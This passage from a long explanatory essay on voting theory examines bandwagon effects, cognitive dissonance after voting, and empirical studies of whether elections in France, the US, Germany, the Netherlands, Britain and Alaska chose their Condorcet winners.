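Experiments make it easier to isolate the effect of being ahead, because researchers can decide who sees a poll. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, Farjam (2021) asked participants to vote on how to divide $1,200 of real money between organisations that campaign on political issues. When participants saw poll results, the most popular option gained 7% more votes on average, while small and middling options lost support. The pattern was similar across voting systems and issues.

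That is a large effect. A candidate with 48% of the vote who gained in the same proportion would have more than 51%. But applying the figure to a national election is risky. People choosing among campaign groups probably have weaker attachments than people choosing a government, and the options in the middle may have lost votes partly for strategic reasons.

French overseas territories provided a test in real elections. Until 2005, voters in French Polynesia and the French territories of the Americas voted on the same Sunday as the mainland, but hours later because of the time difference. Many of them voted after French television had announced the result. The forecasts were very accurate. In the 1981 presidential run-off, the winner's announced share was 51.7% and the final figure was 51.76%. The western territories are so small that they could hardly ever change the outcome. Since 2005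 they have voted on Saturday, before the result is known.

Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, used this reform to measure the effect of knowing the result. They compared the western territories with the overseas territories further east, which had always voted before the mainland result came out. Knowing the result reduced turnout by about 11 percentage points. They found no significant change in parliamentary elections, where each territory elects its own members regardless of the mainland result. Turnout also fell in mainland France during the 2017 presidential run-off, when Belgian and Swiss media published exit polls before voting had ended. The drop was about 3 to 4 percentage points, according to *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*.

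Morton and colleagues also found signs of a bandwagon effect, but this evidence is much weaker. Before the reform, each extra point in the mainland leader's margin went with about 1.2 extra points in the western territories. After it, each extra point on the mainland went with about four points fewer. The later figure relies on only four mainland results, from the two rounds of the 2007 and 2012 presidential elections. The overseas territories more likely had different favourites in those years, since voters are unlikely to punish a candidate by four points for every point of a lead they have not yet heard about. The study cannot show whether people switched to the leader or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

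Lower turnout can still change a pairwise result, as in the earlier example where Right won because some of Left's supporters stayed at home. The effect depends on which side's supporters are more discouraged by news of a lead, and the overseas data do not show which.

A lead in the polls can lose a candidate votes. Barnfield's *The Bandwagon Effect* reports that in the 2020 American presidential election, voters who saw polls with Joe Biden ahead in their state became less likely to vote for him, perhaps because some felt he did not need their help. In the British general election of 2017, however, people who saw polls in which Labour's share was growing became more likely to vote Labour, although the party was behind the Conservatives at the time. Voters may therefore respond in opposite ways to a party being ahead and a party gaining ground. Barnfield also found that people expect a growing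 party to do well even when it is not in the lead.

Other studies also disagree, and Unkelbach, John and Vogel (2022) describe the findings as mixed in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, a study of the 2021 German election. Two of the strongest results come from natural experiments, and they point in opposite directions. In Brazil's 2018 presidential election, technical faults delayed some voters until after the first results were out, and the front-runner did better where there were delays. In India, states banned the publication of polls at different times, and trailing parties did better where people could still see the polls. Both designs have weaknesses. In Brazil, only the people at the end of each queue could have known the results, and the places with delays were not a random sample of the country.

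*Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* (Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022) reviews both cases and offers one reason for the disagreement. If three voters in 100 move to the leader and three others move to the candidate who is behind, six people have changed their votes, but an analyst who looks only at the totals sees no effect. Researchers therefore have to study the two effects in individual voters.

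A study of Poland's 2019 parliamentary election asked 1,007 people how they intended to vote a month beforehand and how they had voted afterwards. Two parties were well ahead in the polls, with about 40% and 25%, and three others trailed with 7% to 15%. Participants also answered questions about their motives and took a 16-question quiz on Polish politics. People who knew less about politics were more likely to move from a trailing party to one of the leading two, while people who cared more about fairness were more likely to move the other way. Both patterns also appeared in two simulated elections, one in the United States and one in the European Union, in which the researchers varied how much participants knew and how much they were thinking about fairness.

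The Polish result counts against the usual explanation of the bandwagon effect, because wanting to belong to the winning side mattered little. Lammers and colleagues think that people who know little about politics use a rule of thumb that the majority is usually right, whereas Granzier and colleagues think voters want to back the winner. The difference matters because the Condorcet winner depends on how voters rank the candidates. A voter who backs the winner for pleasure would still rank the loser higher if asked privately, so her ballot misreports her preferences. But if she takes popularity as a sign of quality, her ranking itself has changed, and a survey would record the leader as her real choice.

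Both explanations may be right for different voters. The Polish study counted a move to either of the two largest parties as a bandwagon, though one of them was 15 points behind the other. People also may not answer frankly when a survey asks whether they like to belong. The French near-ties isolate the reaction to rank far better, but nobody asked those voters why they chose as they did.

### Whether voting for a candidate makes voters like her

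A candidate's standing can change how people vote, and voting may in turn change their opinions. According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger set out in 1957, people feel uncomfortable when their actions conflict with their opinions. They usually cannot undo the action, so they adjust the opinion. A Centre supporter who voted for Left might ease the discomfort by deciding that Left isn't so bad.

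If this happens often, plurality rule could slowly create the preferences that its results seem to reflect. Voters would abandon a candidate they liked because she looked weak, come to prefer the one they voted for instead, and report that preference honestly in the next survey.

Tactical voters are a good group for testing whether voting for a party makes people like it more. Anyone who votes for her favourite party year after year may grow fonder of it from habit, or because it keeps pleasing her. Tactical voters have no such habit of voting for their second choice. Bølstad, Dinas and Riera (2013), in *Tactical voting and party preferences*, studied British tactical voters and found that voting tactically for a party improved people's opinion of it. This supports the theory, but people who are already warming to a party find it easier to vote for it tactically, so part of the improvement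 may have begun before the vote.

American surveys show the same pattern and have the same problem. Artiga González, Capozza and Granic (2022), in *Can Cognitive Dissonance Theory Explain Action Induced Changes in Political Preferences?*, compared voters' ratings of their chosen presidential candidate before and after each election from 1980 to 2020. Ratings rose after the election, and rose more among people who had gone to rallies, given money or tried to persuade others. But people who go to rallies also talk to other supporters, and those conversations, rather than dissonance, could have changed their minds.

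To study the effect without conversations, Artiga González, Capozza and Granic ran an online experiment with about 1,200 Americans in July 2021. Participants first stated their views on corporate tax and legal immigration on scales from 0 to 100. The researchers then invented two candidates, with positions at 10 or 90 on each issue, and assigned each participant the closer one. Participants had 60 seconds to press a button as often as they could, competing against someone from an earlier session, and could win 21 cents. For two thirds of them, winning the contest also won the election for their candidate. The rest did the same task without an election. The researchers matched people with either a very slow or a very fast opponent, so that the result depended largely on chance, and then asked everyone for their views again.

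| Outcome of the contest | Extra movement towards the candidate's policies | Extra rise in the candidate's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lost (552 people) | 3.8 points | 1.6 points (not significant) |
| Won (554 people) | −0.4 points (not significant) | 0.5 points (not significant) |

Movement towards the candidate's policies is the change in the distance between participant and candidate, summed over the two issues, compared with people whose task involved no election. The invented candidate was always on the participant's side of the middle, so the total distance started at no more than 80 points. A movement of 3.8 points is less than 5% of that maximum, or an average of about two points per issue.

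Only the people whose candidate lost changed their views, which makes sense if dissonance is the cause, because effort spent on a loser is harder to justify. But the researchers had predicted a change whether or not the candidate won, and they found no significant effect when they combined winners and losers. Some of the difference also came from the comparison group. People who lost the contest with no election attached moved away from the candidate's views, perhaps because losing had annoyed them. The result is suggestive, and a second experiment designed to test for an effect only among losers would be more convincing.

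In the published version, *Cognitive dissonance, political participation, and changes in policy preferences*, Artiga Gonzalez, Capozza and Granic (2024) conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated the effect of dissonance. But the experiment may understate it, because pressing a button for a made-up politician takes less commitment than voting, and participants had only a few minutes to change their minds.

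Their design also draws on a model that Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen published in 2018, in which people take an action first and their preferences then adjust to fit it. A simple version shows why small adjustments rarely change a ranking. Put voters and candidates on a line from 0 to 100. A voter at x who has voted for a candidate at c moves to a new position x′ that balances two costs, one for leaving her old position and one for disagreeing with her own vote. She chooses x′ to make

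(x′ − x)² + k(x′ − c)²

as small as possible, where k is the weight she puts on consistency with her vote. The answer is x′ = (x + kc)/(1 + k). If k is one ninth, she moves a tenth of the way towards the candidate.

Suppose that Left stands at 30 and Centre at 50, and that a voter at 45 votes strategically for Left. If her vote moves her a tenth of the way towards Left, to 43.5, she is still closer to Centre and would choose it one-on-one. She would have to move more than a third of the way to prefer Left. The midpoint between the parties is 40, so the same shift would change the preference only of voters who started between 40 and about 41. Strategic votes can therefore make a party more acceptable to many people while changing the pairwise preferences of very few.

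### How far a national result could move

A bandwagon for the candidate whom most voters already prefer only increases her margin. It changes the winner of a two-candidate race only when the apparent leader is actually behind, for example because a poll was wrong or because the first round split the other side's votes. Even then, the number of voters who switch must be more than half the gap, because each switch narrows it by two votes. If A appears to lead but 51 of 100 voters prefer B and 49 prefer A, one switch to A produces a tie and two make A the winner.

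In the 2012 French presidential election, François Hollande led Nicolas Sarkozy by 28.6% to 27.2% in the first round and won the run-off by 51.6% to 48.4%. He would still have won without the benefit of coming first if that was worth 0.2 points of the vote, as it was between candidates from different camps in the two-qualifier races, but not if it was worth 1.9 points, the highest estimate for all two-qualifier races. The lower figure is more plausible, because withdrawals inflate the higher one and because voters know presidential candidates far better than local ones. In 1988 and 2007 the run-off margins were eight and six points, too large for either figure to have changed the result. In 1981 and 1995 the candidate who had come second in the first round won the run-off.

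Being ahead is more likely to change results in local contests because there are so many of them. Granzier and colleagues calculated that, in 3.1% of the French races where both of the top two ran in the second round, the first-round leader finished less than 1.3 points ahead of the other. They chose 1.3 points because it was their lowest estimate of how much first place adds to a candidate's vote across all races, including those with a third candidate. A few extra seats won this way could give a party a majority in a closely divided parliament, even if the national vote barely moved.

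Elections close enough for a bandwagon effect to decide often have no clear leader for voters to follow. In the United States in 2024, Trump beat Harris by about one and a half points, so a switch by fewer than one voter in 100 would have reversed the popular vote, but the national polls had been nearly level. An official first-round result is an exception, because it shows who is ahead however small the gap.

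In a contest between two candidates, people who vote for the one they prefer only come to like that candidate more, so preference change through voting could not reverse the result by itself. It matters for comparisons with a candidate whom voters have abandoned. In the 100-voter election, Centre beats Left by 60 to 40, and 13 people prefer Centre to Left but vote for Left. Eleven of them would have to change their ranking to make Left the Condorcet winner. Even if all 12 Centre supporters who vote for Right came to prefer Right, Centre would still beat Right by 53 to 47. A shift of two points on a 100-point scale, among people whose candidate lost, is far too small to make Left the Condorcet winner in one election. Shifts could add up if the same voters repeatedly deserted the same candidate, but a nine-minute experiment cannot show whether they do.

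## Finding the Condorcet winner in real elections

Researchers who want to know whether an election chose the Condorcet winner usually start with the vote count. The count settles the question only when one candidate has more than half of the votes and people voted sincerely. Without a majority, any candidate could lose to any other in a pairwise comparison, since everyone who voted for someone else may prefer the same rival. A candidate with 45% would usually beat one with 5%, but this depends on the preferences of the other 50%, whose ballots record only a first choice.

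Majority winners have become rare in some countries. Germany elects part of its parliament by plurality, in 299 districts. Barbaro and Steiner (2022) found in *Majority principle and indeterminacy in German elections* that 82% of the district winners had a majority in 1972 and only 4% in 2017.

### The American vote of 2024

Donald Trump narrowly missed a majority in 2024. Officially, he won about 77.3 million votes (49.8%) to Kamala Harris's 75.0 million (48.3%), and minor candidates won 2.9 million. Trump's lead of 2.3 million was smaller than the minor-candidate vote, so in principle those voters could have put Harris ahead in a head-to-head comparison. If all of them had a preference between the two, Harris would have needed about 2.6 million of the 2.9 million, or nearly 90%. The Green Papers, a website that collects election returns, has an unofficial tally with 3.3 million other votes,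 which lowers the required share to about 85%.

Neither share is plausible. About 1.4 million of these people voted for Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had endorsed Trump, or for Chase Oliver, the Libertarian. If that group had split evenly between Trump and Harris, Harris would have gained at most 1.5 million votes from the rest, short of the 2.3 million she needed. Trump was almost certainly the pairwise winner against Harris, although the ballots alone do not prove it.

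The same calculation works for a single state. In Michigan, Trump led Harris by 80,103 votes in the official returns published by the Clerk of the House, and other candidates received 111,017. Harris would have needed 86% of those to beat Trump head-to-head. The largest share, 44,607, went to the Green candidate, Jill Stein, and many of her voters may have preferred Harris, but another 49,225 people voted for Kennedy or Oliver.

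### Three substitutes for a full ranking

Researchers learn about voters' second choices from surveys in which people rate the candidates, ballots from places where voters rank candidates, and polls about hypothetical two-way races. The electoral system affects all three sources.

Ratings are the easiest to collect. A survey asks people to score each party, often from 0 to 10, and the researcher turns the scores into rankings. Someone who gives A two points, B four and C one ranks them B, A, C, and equal scores count as indifference. But survey designers decide which parties to ask about, and they naturally pick the ones that matter in the country's politics, which under plurality rule may be only two. Many of these surveys also take place after the election, when the campaign and the result may already have changed people's opinions.

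Ranked ballots are real votes, and most American ones come from instant-runoff elections. Voters may leave some candidates unranked, follow a candidate's advice on how to rank the others, or rank strategically. The candidates also decided to run with that system in mind.

Head-to-head polls come closest to the definition because they ask people to choose between two named candidates. But the number of pairs grows quickly, reaching 15 with six candidates, so pollsters tend to ask about the pairs they expect in the final election, which are the ones that primaries and plurality rule are likely to produce. These polls seldom include a centrist whom nobody expects to run.

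### 253 elections in 59 countries

In the broadest study, *On the Prevalence of Condorcet’s Paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) analysed 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections from 1996 to 2021. They used data from the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, a research programme whose members put the same questions into national surveys after elections. More than 424,000 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. For every pair in each election, they used these ratings to count how many people preferred each side.

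They found no majority cycle at the top of any parliamentary election and only one in the presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. To allow for sampling error, they resampled each survey 10,000 times. About 70% of the new samples for Peru in 2011 had no cycle. In Peru's 2021 election, the original sample had a Condorcet winner, but about 11% of the new samples had a cycle, so surveys of this size cannot establish whether either election had one.

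Cycles were just as rare lower down the rankings. Barbaro and Kurella checked all 8,099 groups of three parties or candidates and found cycles in five of them. If every possible ranking were equally common, cycles would occur in 8.77% of three-candidate elections, or about 22 of the 253, and in 17.55% of four-candidate elections.

Because nearly every election had a Condorcet winner, Barbaro and Kurella could also estimate Condorcet efficiency, the share of such elections in which the Condorcet winner wins. In parliamentary elections, winning may mean coming first, supplying the prime minister or joining the government.

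| | Plurality (26) | Proportional (135) | Mixed (51) | Presidential (41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner came first | 68% | 61% | 82% | 79% |
| Condorcet winner became prime minister or president | 88% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Condorcet winner joined the government | 92% | 89% | 98% | n/a |
| Condorcet loser joined the government or won the presidency | 0% | 13% | 6% | 2% |

Brackets show the number of elections. Only 26 were held under plurality rule, so the 68% could plausibly be anything from 51% to 81% and is not clearly different from the proportional figure. The evidence for a difference in the second row is stronger. Plurality systems often give one party enough seats to govern alone, and in these data that party was usually the Condorcet winner. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was more often a junior coalition partner.

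Barbaro and Kurella also applied Borda's points system to the same ratings, and it picked the Condorcet winner in about 93% of elections. That figure probably overstates how well Borda's method would do in real elections, because it comes from survey answers, whereas the figures in the table reflect real campaigns, strategic votes and district boundaries.

### What the ratings leave out

The study required ratings of at least three parties or candidates. This excluded most presidential elections in the United States, the best-known case of two-party competition under plurality rule, because the surveys had asked about only two candidates even though others were running.

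Barbaro and Kurella also assumed that anyone who rated B but not A preferred B, which can change the pairwise winner. Suppose that 60 of 100 people rate both a large party and a small one, and 40 of them prefer the small one. The other 40 people rate only the large party. Under Barbaro and Kurella's assumption, the large party wins by 60 to 40, but among people who rated both, the small one wins by 40 to 20. The assumption is reasonable for forecasting votes, since few people vote for a party they know nothing about. It also rewards parties for being familiar, as plurality rule does for the two largest.

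Treating each country as one large district also hurts regional parties. The Bloc Québécois, which runs only in Quebec, was the Condorcet loser in all six Canadian elections in the data, but most of the people who ranked it last could not vote for it. Because the analysis uses national districts, the 68% figure for plurality systems does not measure how often each actual district elected its own Condorcet winner.

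Party ratings can also differ from votes because people may like one party better and still vote for the other's candidate. In the American data for 2004, the Democratic Party is the Condorcet winner, but George W. Bush, a Republican, won a majority of the popular vote. Assuming people voted sincerely, Bush was the Condorcet winner among the presidential candidates.

The presidential results need particular care. Barbaro and Kurella highlight Mexico's 2000 election, where they find that Vicente Fox won despite being the Condorcet loser and that Cuauhtémoc Cárdenas, who came third, was the Condorcet winner. Yet their list of party results for that year gives the Condorcet winner as the Alliance for Change, the coalition that nominated Fox. An error in the candidate data seems more likely than voters liking the coalition best and its candidate least. The list also names Pedro Castillo as the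 Condorcet winner of Peru's 2016 election, five years before he first ran for president. Wrong labels would not create or hide a cycle, but they would affect the estimates of efficiency.

### A pairwise winner with 7% of the vote

The Dutch results show how few first preferences a Condorcet winner may have. Democrats 66 (D66), a liberal party close to the centre, was the Condorcet winner in 2010, 2017 and 2021, with about 7%, 12% and 15% of the vote. In 2010 five parties were larger. An earlier study by Van Deemen and Vergunst, using different data, found that D66 was also the Condorcet winner in 1994, when it won 15.5%.

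Dutch elections distribute seats almost exactly in proportion to the national vote, so D66 won 10 of the 150 seats with its 7%. The party joined the governments formed after the 2017 and 2021 elections and came first in 2025 with about 17%.

Under plurality rule, D66's 7% of the vote, spread across the country, would probably have won no seats, and Duverger's psychological effect would have drawn its supporters and politicians towards larger parties. After a few elections, the survey designers might have stopped asking about D66. Researchers would then have found a different Condorcet winner, even if voters' opinions of the party had not changed.

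Barbaro and Kurella (2025) report that a 2013 study by Paul Abramson and colleagues identified the Liberal Democrats as the Condorcet winner in a British general election. They give the election year as 2005, but this looks like a slip, because the study is about the 2010 election and Labour is the Condorcet winner for 2005 in their own data. In 2010 the Liberal Democrats won 23% of the vote and 57 of the 650 seats. They became the junior partner in a coalition with the Conservatives, and in 2015 they won eight seats.

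Barbaro and Kurella have data for five other British elections. The Condorcet winner took the most seats in 1997, 2005, 2015 and 2019, but in 2017 Labour was the Condorcet winner and the Conservatives took the most seats. Including 2010, the Condorcet winner took the most seats in four of six elections. No party won a majority of seats in the two exceptions, 2010 and 2017.

In the ratings for both 1997 and 2005, the Conservatives were the Condorcet loser, even though they were the second-largest party in parliament. Right is in the same position in the 100-voter election, where it comes second in first preferences but loses to both rivals. In 2005 the Conservatives won 198 seats and the Liberal Democrats 62, although more people in the survey preferred the Liberal Democrats to the Conservatives than the reverse. Plurality rule put the Condorcet winner in government, but it also made the Condorcet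 loser the only realistic alternative.

### German districts

Barbaro and Steiner studied individual German districts, which elect candidates by plurality rule. Germans cast one vote for a district candidate and another for a party list. The second vote determines each party's overall share of seats, so small parties have a reason to keep operating and to run district candidates. German districts therefore have a larger number of serious candidates than is usual under plurality rule.

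No survey covers enough people in each district for a direct comparison, so Barbaro and Steiner built the rankings indirectly. They used 36,689 respondents to 2017 polls who had ranked their top three parties and rated the main ones. For each of ten regions, they worked out how each party's supporters ranked the other parties. If 15% of Green supporters in Bavaria had a certain ranking, they gave that ranking to 15% of the people who had voted for the Green candidate in each Bavarian district. They then ran every pairwise comparison in all 299 districts.

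Every district had a Condorcet winner, but in 33 of them, or 11%, somebody else won the seat. In 28 of the 33, a Christian Democrat won the seat although the Condorcet winner was a Social Democrat. One was Berlin-Tempelhof-Schöneberg, where the Christian Democrat won with 28.9% of the vote, while the Social Democrats took 22.0%, the Greens 18.9% and the Left 10.8%. In one Leipzig district the Condorcet winner had only 13.7% of the vote.

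The far-right Alternative for Germany won three districts, all in Saxony, and its candidate was the Condorcet loser in each. In Görlitz, its candidate beat the Christian Democrat by 32.4% to 31.4%. More than 90% of voters in the polls ranked the party either first or last, so it had almost no second preferences.

The estimate assumes that people rank candidates as they rank parties and that a party's supporters think alike throughout a region. A popular local politician could therefore make it wrong in either direction. Strategic voting has a more predictable effect. If a Green supporter votes for the Social Democrat to stop the Christian Democrat, the simulation treats her as a Social Democrat supporter. This does not distort the comparison between the two leading candidates, because she does prefer the Social Democrat to the Christian Democrat, but it overstates the Social Democrat's support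 against the Green.

In a post-election survey, about 10% of voters cast such votes, choosing either the Free Democrats' list and a Christian Democratic candidate, or the Green or Left list and a Social Democratic candidate. If the true Condorcet winner's supporters voted for another candidate, the simulation could miss her. This source of error is more likely to make the figure of 33 too low than too high.

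### Trump in 2016

In the 2016 Republican primaries, Trump won a series of states against a crowded field, and many commentators thought that a single opponent would have beaten him. Woon, Craig and colleagues (2018) tested this claim in *Trump is not a (Condorcet) loser!* Just before the first primaries, they asked 755 likely Republican voters, recruited online, to compare the six leading candidates. They also used ratings by 440 Republicans from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey.

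| Trump against | Online sample | National Election Studies sample |
|---|---|---|
| Jeb Bush | 54–38 | 61–35 |
| Chris Christie | 55–36 | not asked |
| Ben Carson | 49–43 | 48–47 |
| Ted Cruz | 48–46 | 51–44 |
| Marco Rubio | 48–47 | 51–45 |

Trump led every rival in both samples, so on these figures he was the Condorcet winner. Woon and colleagues apply a stricter standard, which requires a candidate to have the support of more than half of all respondents, counting indifferent respondents in the total. Some of the leads are also within sampling error. For both reasons, Woon and colleagues conclude that Trump was neither the Condorcet winner nor the Condorcet loser but belonged to the "core", the set of candidates whom no rival beats.

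Which candidate led also depended on the question format, though chance may explain part of the difference. Some online respondents chose between candidates two at a time, and they put Cruz ahead of Trump by 46.5% to 45.0% and Rubio ahead of Trump by 47.8% to 45.0%. Others ranked all six candidates, and they put Trump ahead of Cruz by 52.1% to 46.2% and ahead of Rubio by 52.4% to 46.2%.

Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, a Danish political scientist, reached a different result with later polls. According to Woon and colleagues' summary, he found Trump roughly level with Cruz and Rubio in January 2016, which fits their own findings. In two polls from March, Republicans preferred Cruz to Trump, and in the second they also preferred Rubio and John Kasich to him, which made Trump the Condorcet loser. Woon and colleagues note that these polls did not let people say they were indifferent. They also suspect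 that the second poll was unusual, since it gave Trump 30% of first choices while ten polls from those weeks averaged 40.4%.

Opinions may also have changed between January and March, as several candidates dropped out and the rest attacked Trump for weeks. The January data weaken the claim that Trump won only because the field was divided. But Woon and colleagues go too far in concluding that coordination among the party's leaders would have made little difference, since Trump led Rubio by less than one point in their own main sample.

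For the 2016 general election, Richard Potthoff and Michael Munger (2021) used ratings from the National Election Studies and found that Trump was apparently the Condorcet loser among four candidates. More people rated Hillary Clinton above Trump than below him, as they did the Libertarian, Gary Johnson, and the Green, Jill Stein. They found no clear Condorcet winner but thought it might have been Johnson, who received about 3% of the vote.

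Clinton's pairwise win over Trump is easy to believe because she also won more votes. The results for Johnson and Stein are more doubtful. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, a person who knows nothing about Johnson may well give him a 50, which places him above every candidate that person dislikes. If the person leaves him unrated, Barbaro and Kurella's method places him below every candidate they rated. Plurality rule helps to keep minor candidates unknown, so researchers can make Johnson look very weak or very strong depending on how they treat voters who have no real opinion of him.

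### Alaska and other ranked ballots

Ranked ballots avoid this problem because voters know that their rankings may decide who takes office. In the August 2022 special election for Alaska's House seat, described in the first section, Mary Peltola had about 40% of first choices, Sarah Palin 31% and Nick Begich 29%. Begich was the Condorcet winner, but he was eliminated first under instant-runoff voting, and Peltola then beat Palin. Peltola would also have won under plurality rule if voters had made the same first choices. As in the 100-voter election, the candidate in the middle had the fewest first choices but won both pairwise comparisons.

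*Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts Begich's head-to-head margin over Peltola at only about 8,500 votes. Palin had encouraged her supporters to rank nobody else, and 36% of them, about 21,000 people, did so. Their ballots do not show whether they preferred Begich or Peltola. About 70% of them would have had to prefer Peltola, a Democrat, to Begich, a Republican like Palin, to overturn the result. Roughly nine in ten of the Palin supporters who did rank another candidate put Begich ahead of Peltola, so it is fairly safe to call him the Condorcet winner. Two years later, with Palin out of the race, he beat Peltola and won the seat.

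Burlington, Vermont, had a similar election for mayor in 2009. Andy Montroll, a Democrat, would have beaten each of his rivals one-on-one, but he was eliminated before the final round, which Bob Kiss won. Kurt Wright, who had the most first-choice votes, would have lost one-on-one to either Montroll or Kiss.

Collections of ranked ballots also confirm that cycles are rare. In the older collections that Barbaro and Steiner review, researchers found no cycles in five presidential elections of the American Psychological Association or in 36 elections held by private organisations in Britain, and the economist Nicolaus Tideman found extremely few in a set of 87. Cycles have occasionally occurred in American city elections, such as the 2021 contest for the Ward 2 seat on Minneapolis's city council. One weakness of such collections is that many ballots can be incomplete. In the psychologists' elections,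 fewer than half of the voters ranked every candidate and a quarter named only their favourite. The researchers relied on the voters who gave full rankings, who may not have thought like the rest.

### When voters know less or rank fewer candidates

Missing rankings can also change who the Condorcet winner appears to be. In the 100-voter election, Centre beats Left by 60 to 40 because all 35 of Right's supporters rank Centre second. If 21 of them rank only Right, Centre's 60 falls to 39, and Left wins the comparison by 40 to 39. Left also beats Right, so Left is the Condorcet winner on these ballots, although no voter's opinion has changed.

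McCune and colleagues measured this effect with simulations. They placed 100,001 voters on a line from −0.5 (left) to 0.5 (right), based on each American state's answers in the Cooperative Election Study, a large political survey. They drew three or four of the voters at random as candidates and had everyone rank them by distance. They then made the voters less ideal, so that some left distant candidates off their ballots or ranked only one at random, some stayed home when no candidate was close to them, and some misjudged where the candidates stood. They ran each version 100,000 times per state and recorded how far the winner was from the median voter.

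These are the average distances for Michigan with three candidates and an electorate divided into two camps:

| Behaviour of voters | Condorcet winner | Plurality winner |
|---|---|---|
| Know everything, rank everyone, all vote | 0.158 | 0.227 |
| Misjudge candidates' positions | 0.158 | 0.235 |
| Leave distant candidates unranked | 0.167 | 0.227 |
| 35%, chosen at random, rank only one | 0.184 | 0.227 |
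| Stay home if no candidate is close | 0.215 | 0.268 |
| Misjudge, leave candidates unranked and stay home | 0.217 | 0.266 |

Mistakes about the candidates' positions hardly matter, because errors in one direction cancel errors in the other. But partial rankings and abstention both push the apparent Condorcet winner away from the middle. Partial rankings don't change the plurality winner, since plurality rule uses only first choices. The gap between the two winners shrinks from 44% to 23%, but the plurality winner is still more extreme.

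With four candidates, the effect on ranked voting is larger. Averaged across all states, the instant-runoff winner was 40.6% further from the median voter than the Condorcet winner when voters behaved ideally, but 5.8% further when they had all three faults.

McCune and colleagues chose the rates of partial ranking to match real American elections, where about a third of voters rank only one candidate. They had no similar evidence for the size of voters' mistakes, and they concede that people might fill in their ballots differently if pairwise comparisons decided the winner. They think candidates would then have more reason to ask their supporters to rank only them, as Palin did. The simulations therefore give no firm estimate of how often real ballots fail to reveal the Condorcet winner, but they show that the risk is greatest for a centrist, whose support comes mostly from second preferences.

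More than 99% of the simulated elections still had a Condorcet winner, so incomplete ballots affect who that person is much more than whether there is one.

### Does two-party politics explain the lack of cycles?

Since two candidates cannot form a cycle, one might suspect that cycles are rare because electoral systems leave too few candidates.

The evidence is mostly against this. The elections Barbaro and Kurella studied have an average of 32 groups of three parties, which requires nearly seven parties. More than half of these elections used proportional representation, which lets small parties survive. The British private organisations and the American psychologists had no two-party system either. In Germany, Barbaro and Steiner compared six parties in each of 299 districts and found no cycles.

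Ideology is a better explanation for the rarity of cycles. Barbaro and Kurella found that each extra step between a voter and a party on an 11-point left-right scale lowered the voter's rating of that party by about 0.46 points, and that the effect was similar across elections. If most voters judge parties by their distance along one line, preferences are roughly single-peaked and Black's theorem applies. The relationship is loose, since their model accounts for only 27% of the variation in ratings. Barbaro and Kurella also admit that they cannot test the explanation properly, because they have almost no elections with cycles to compare with the rest.

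Barbaro and Steiner tested one way a cycle might arise in Germany. In this scenario, the electorate consists of three equal groups. Left-wing voters rank the Left first, then the Christian Democrats, then the Alternative for Germany. Centre-right voters rank the Christian Democrats first, then the Alternative, then the Left. Voters who dislike all established parties rank the Alternative first, then the Left, then the Christian Democrats. Each party would lose to one of the others by two groups to one. But the third group hardly exists. People who voted for the Left rated the Alternative even lower than other parties' voters did, and the Alternative's voters disliked the Left in turn.

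Polarisation can prevent cycles in a second way. Three parties can form a cycle only if each is some voter's middle choice, and hardly any voters rank the Alternative in the middle.

Kurrild-Klitgaard found a probable cycle in Denmark's 1994 election, which is outside Barbaro and Kurella's data. When Barbaro and Kurella broke ties by adding small random amounts to every rating, cycles appeared in more than 5% of runs for four elections. Tied ratings may therefore hide cycles in a few close elections, but these are a small minority.

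The existence of a Condorcet winner means less in two-party politics. In the Netherlands, it means that voters preferred one party to every other party in a long list. Most American presidential surveys ask about only two candidates, so there is a Condorcet winner unless the two tie.

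## What a pairwise win says about the will of the voters

The winner of a two-candidate election is automatically the Condorcet winner, so that status alone is weak evidence that voters wanted that person above everyone else. How weak depends on how much the electoral system affected the result. The weakest claim about this effect is that a candidate is only the Condorcet winner of a particular set of candidates. A stronger claim is that plurality ballots can indicate the wrong pairwise winner even within that set. The strongest is that the contest shapes voters' preferences, so even a perfect survey would partly measure the effects of the electoral system.

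### One set of ballots, two Condorcet winners

Maine Democrats ranked their candidates for governor in the June 2026 primary. Nirav Shah had the most first choices, with 27%, but Hannah Pingree won the instant-runoff count. Evan Rosenman (2026), in *A ranked-choice election in Maine*, used the published ballots to compare the four leading candidates in pairs. Pingree won all three of her comparisons, so she was the Condorcet winner among the four.

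A few weeks later, the campaign of the party's Senate nominee collapsed. Three of the top contenders to replace him had lost to Pingree: Shah, Troy Jackson and Shenna Bellows. News reports called Shah the runner-up, but on the ballots from the race against Pingree, Bellows was the Condorcet winner among the three. She beat Shah by 45% to 43% and Jackson by 48% to 33%, although the instant-runoff count had eliminated her before either of them.

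Whether a candidate is the Condorcet winner depends, by definition, on which candidates are compared, but people dispute whether that matters. Andrew Gelman, the statistician on whose blog Rosenman's analysis appeared, thinks it matters a great deal. He points out that many people could do a senator's job, so most of the choosing is over before anyone compares candidates in pairs. He calls the Condorcet criterion "a blind alley" and would rather add up each candidate's strengths and weaknesses. Bellows's score need not change when Pingree leaves the list, which is a clear advantage of this method, but somebody still has to decide which candidates to score.

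The usual reply is that every choice needs a limited set of options and that someone must limit it, since nobody could compare every adult in Maine with every other. Foley, in *Bracket Voting*, accepts this and imagines a dozen candidates competing for four places in a final round. One reasonable method picks A, B, C and D, and another picks A, B, E and F. Even if the final uses the best possible rule, A may win the first final and B the second, although no voter has changed her mind about anyone. (This cannot happen if one of the twelve would beat each of the others one-on-one and reaches both finals.) Foley concludes that such an electorate has no single "pure" result, and that the winner is legitimate because she won under fair rules set in advance by the constitution.

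Fair rules give the losers a good reason to accept a result, but they do not show that the winner was the person most voters wanted. Foley thinks electing a Condorcet winner is the best outcome when there is one, so it is reasonable to criticise a method of limiting the field if it often removes such a candidate. He makes this criticism in his argument about Nikki Haley in 2024. Somebody had to limit the field that year, but it did not have to be Republican primary voters alone.

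### Ballots that point to the wrong candidate

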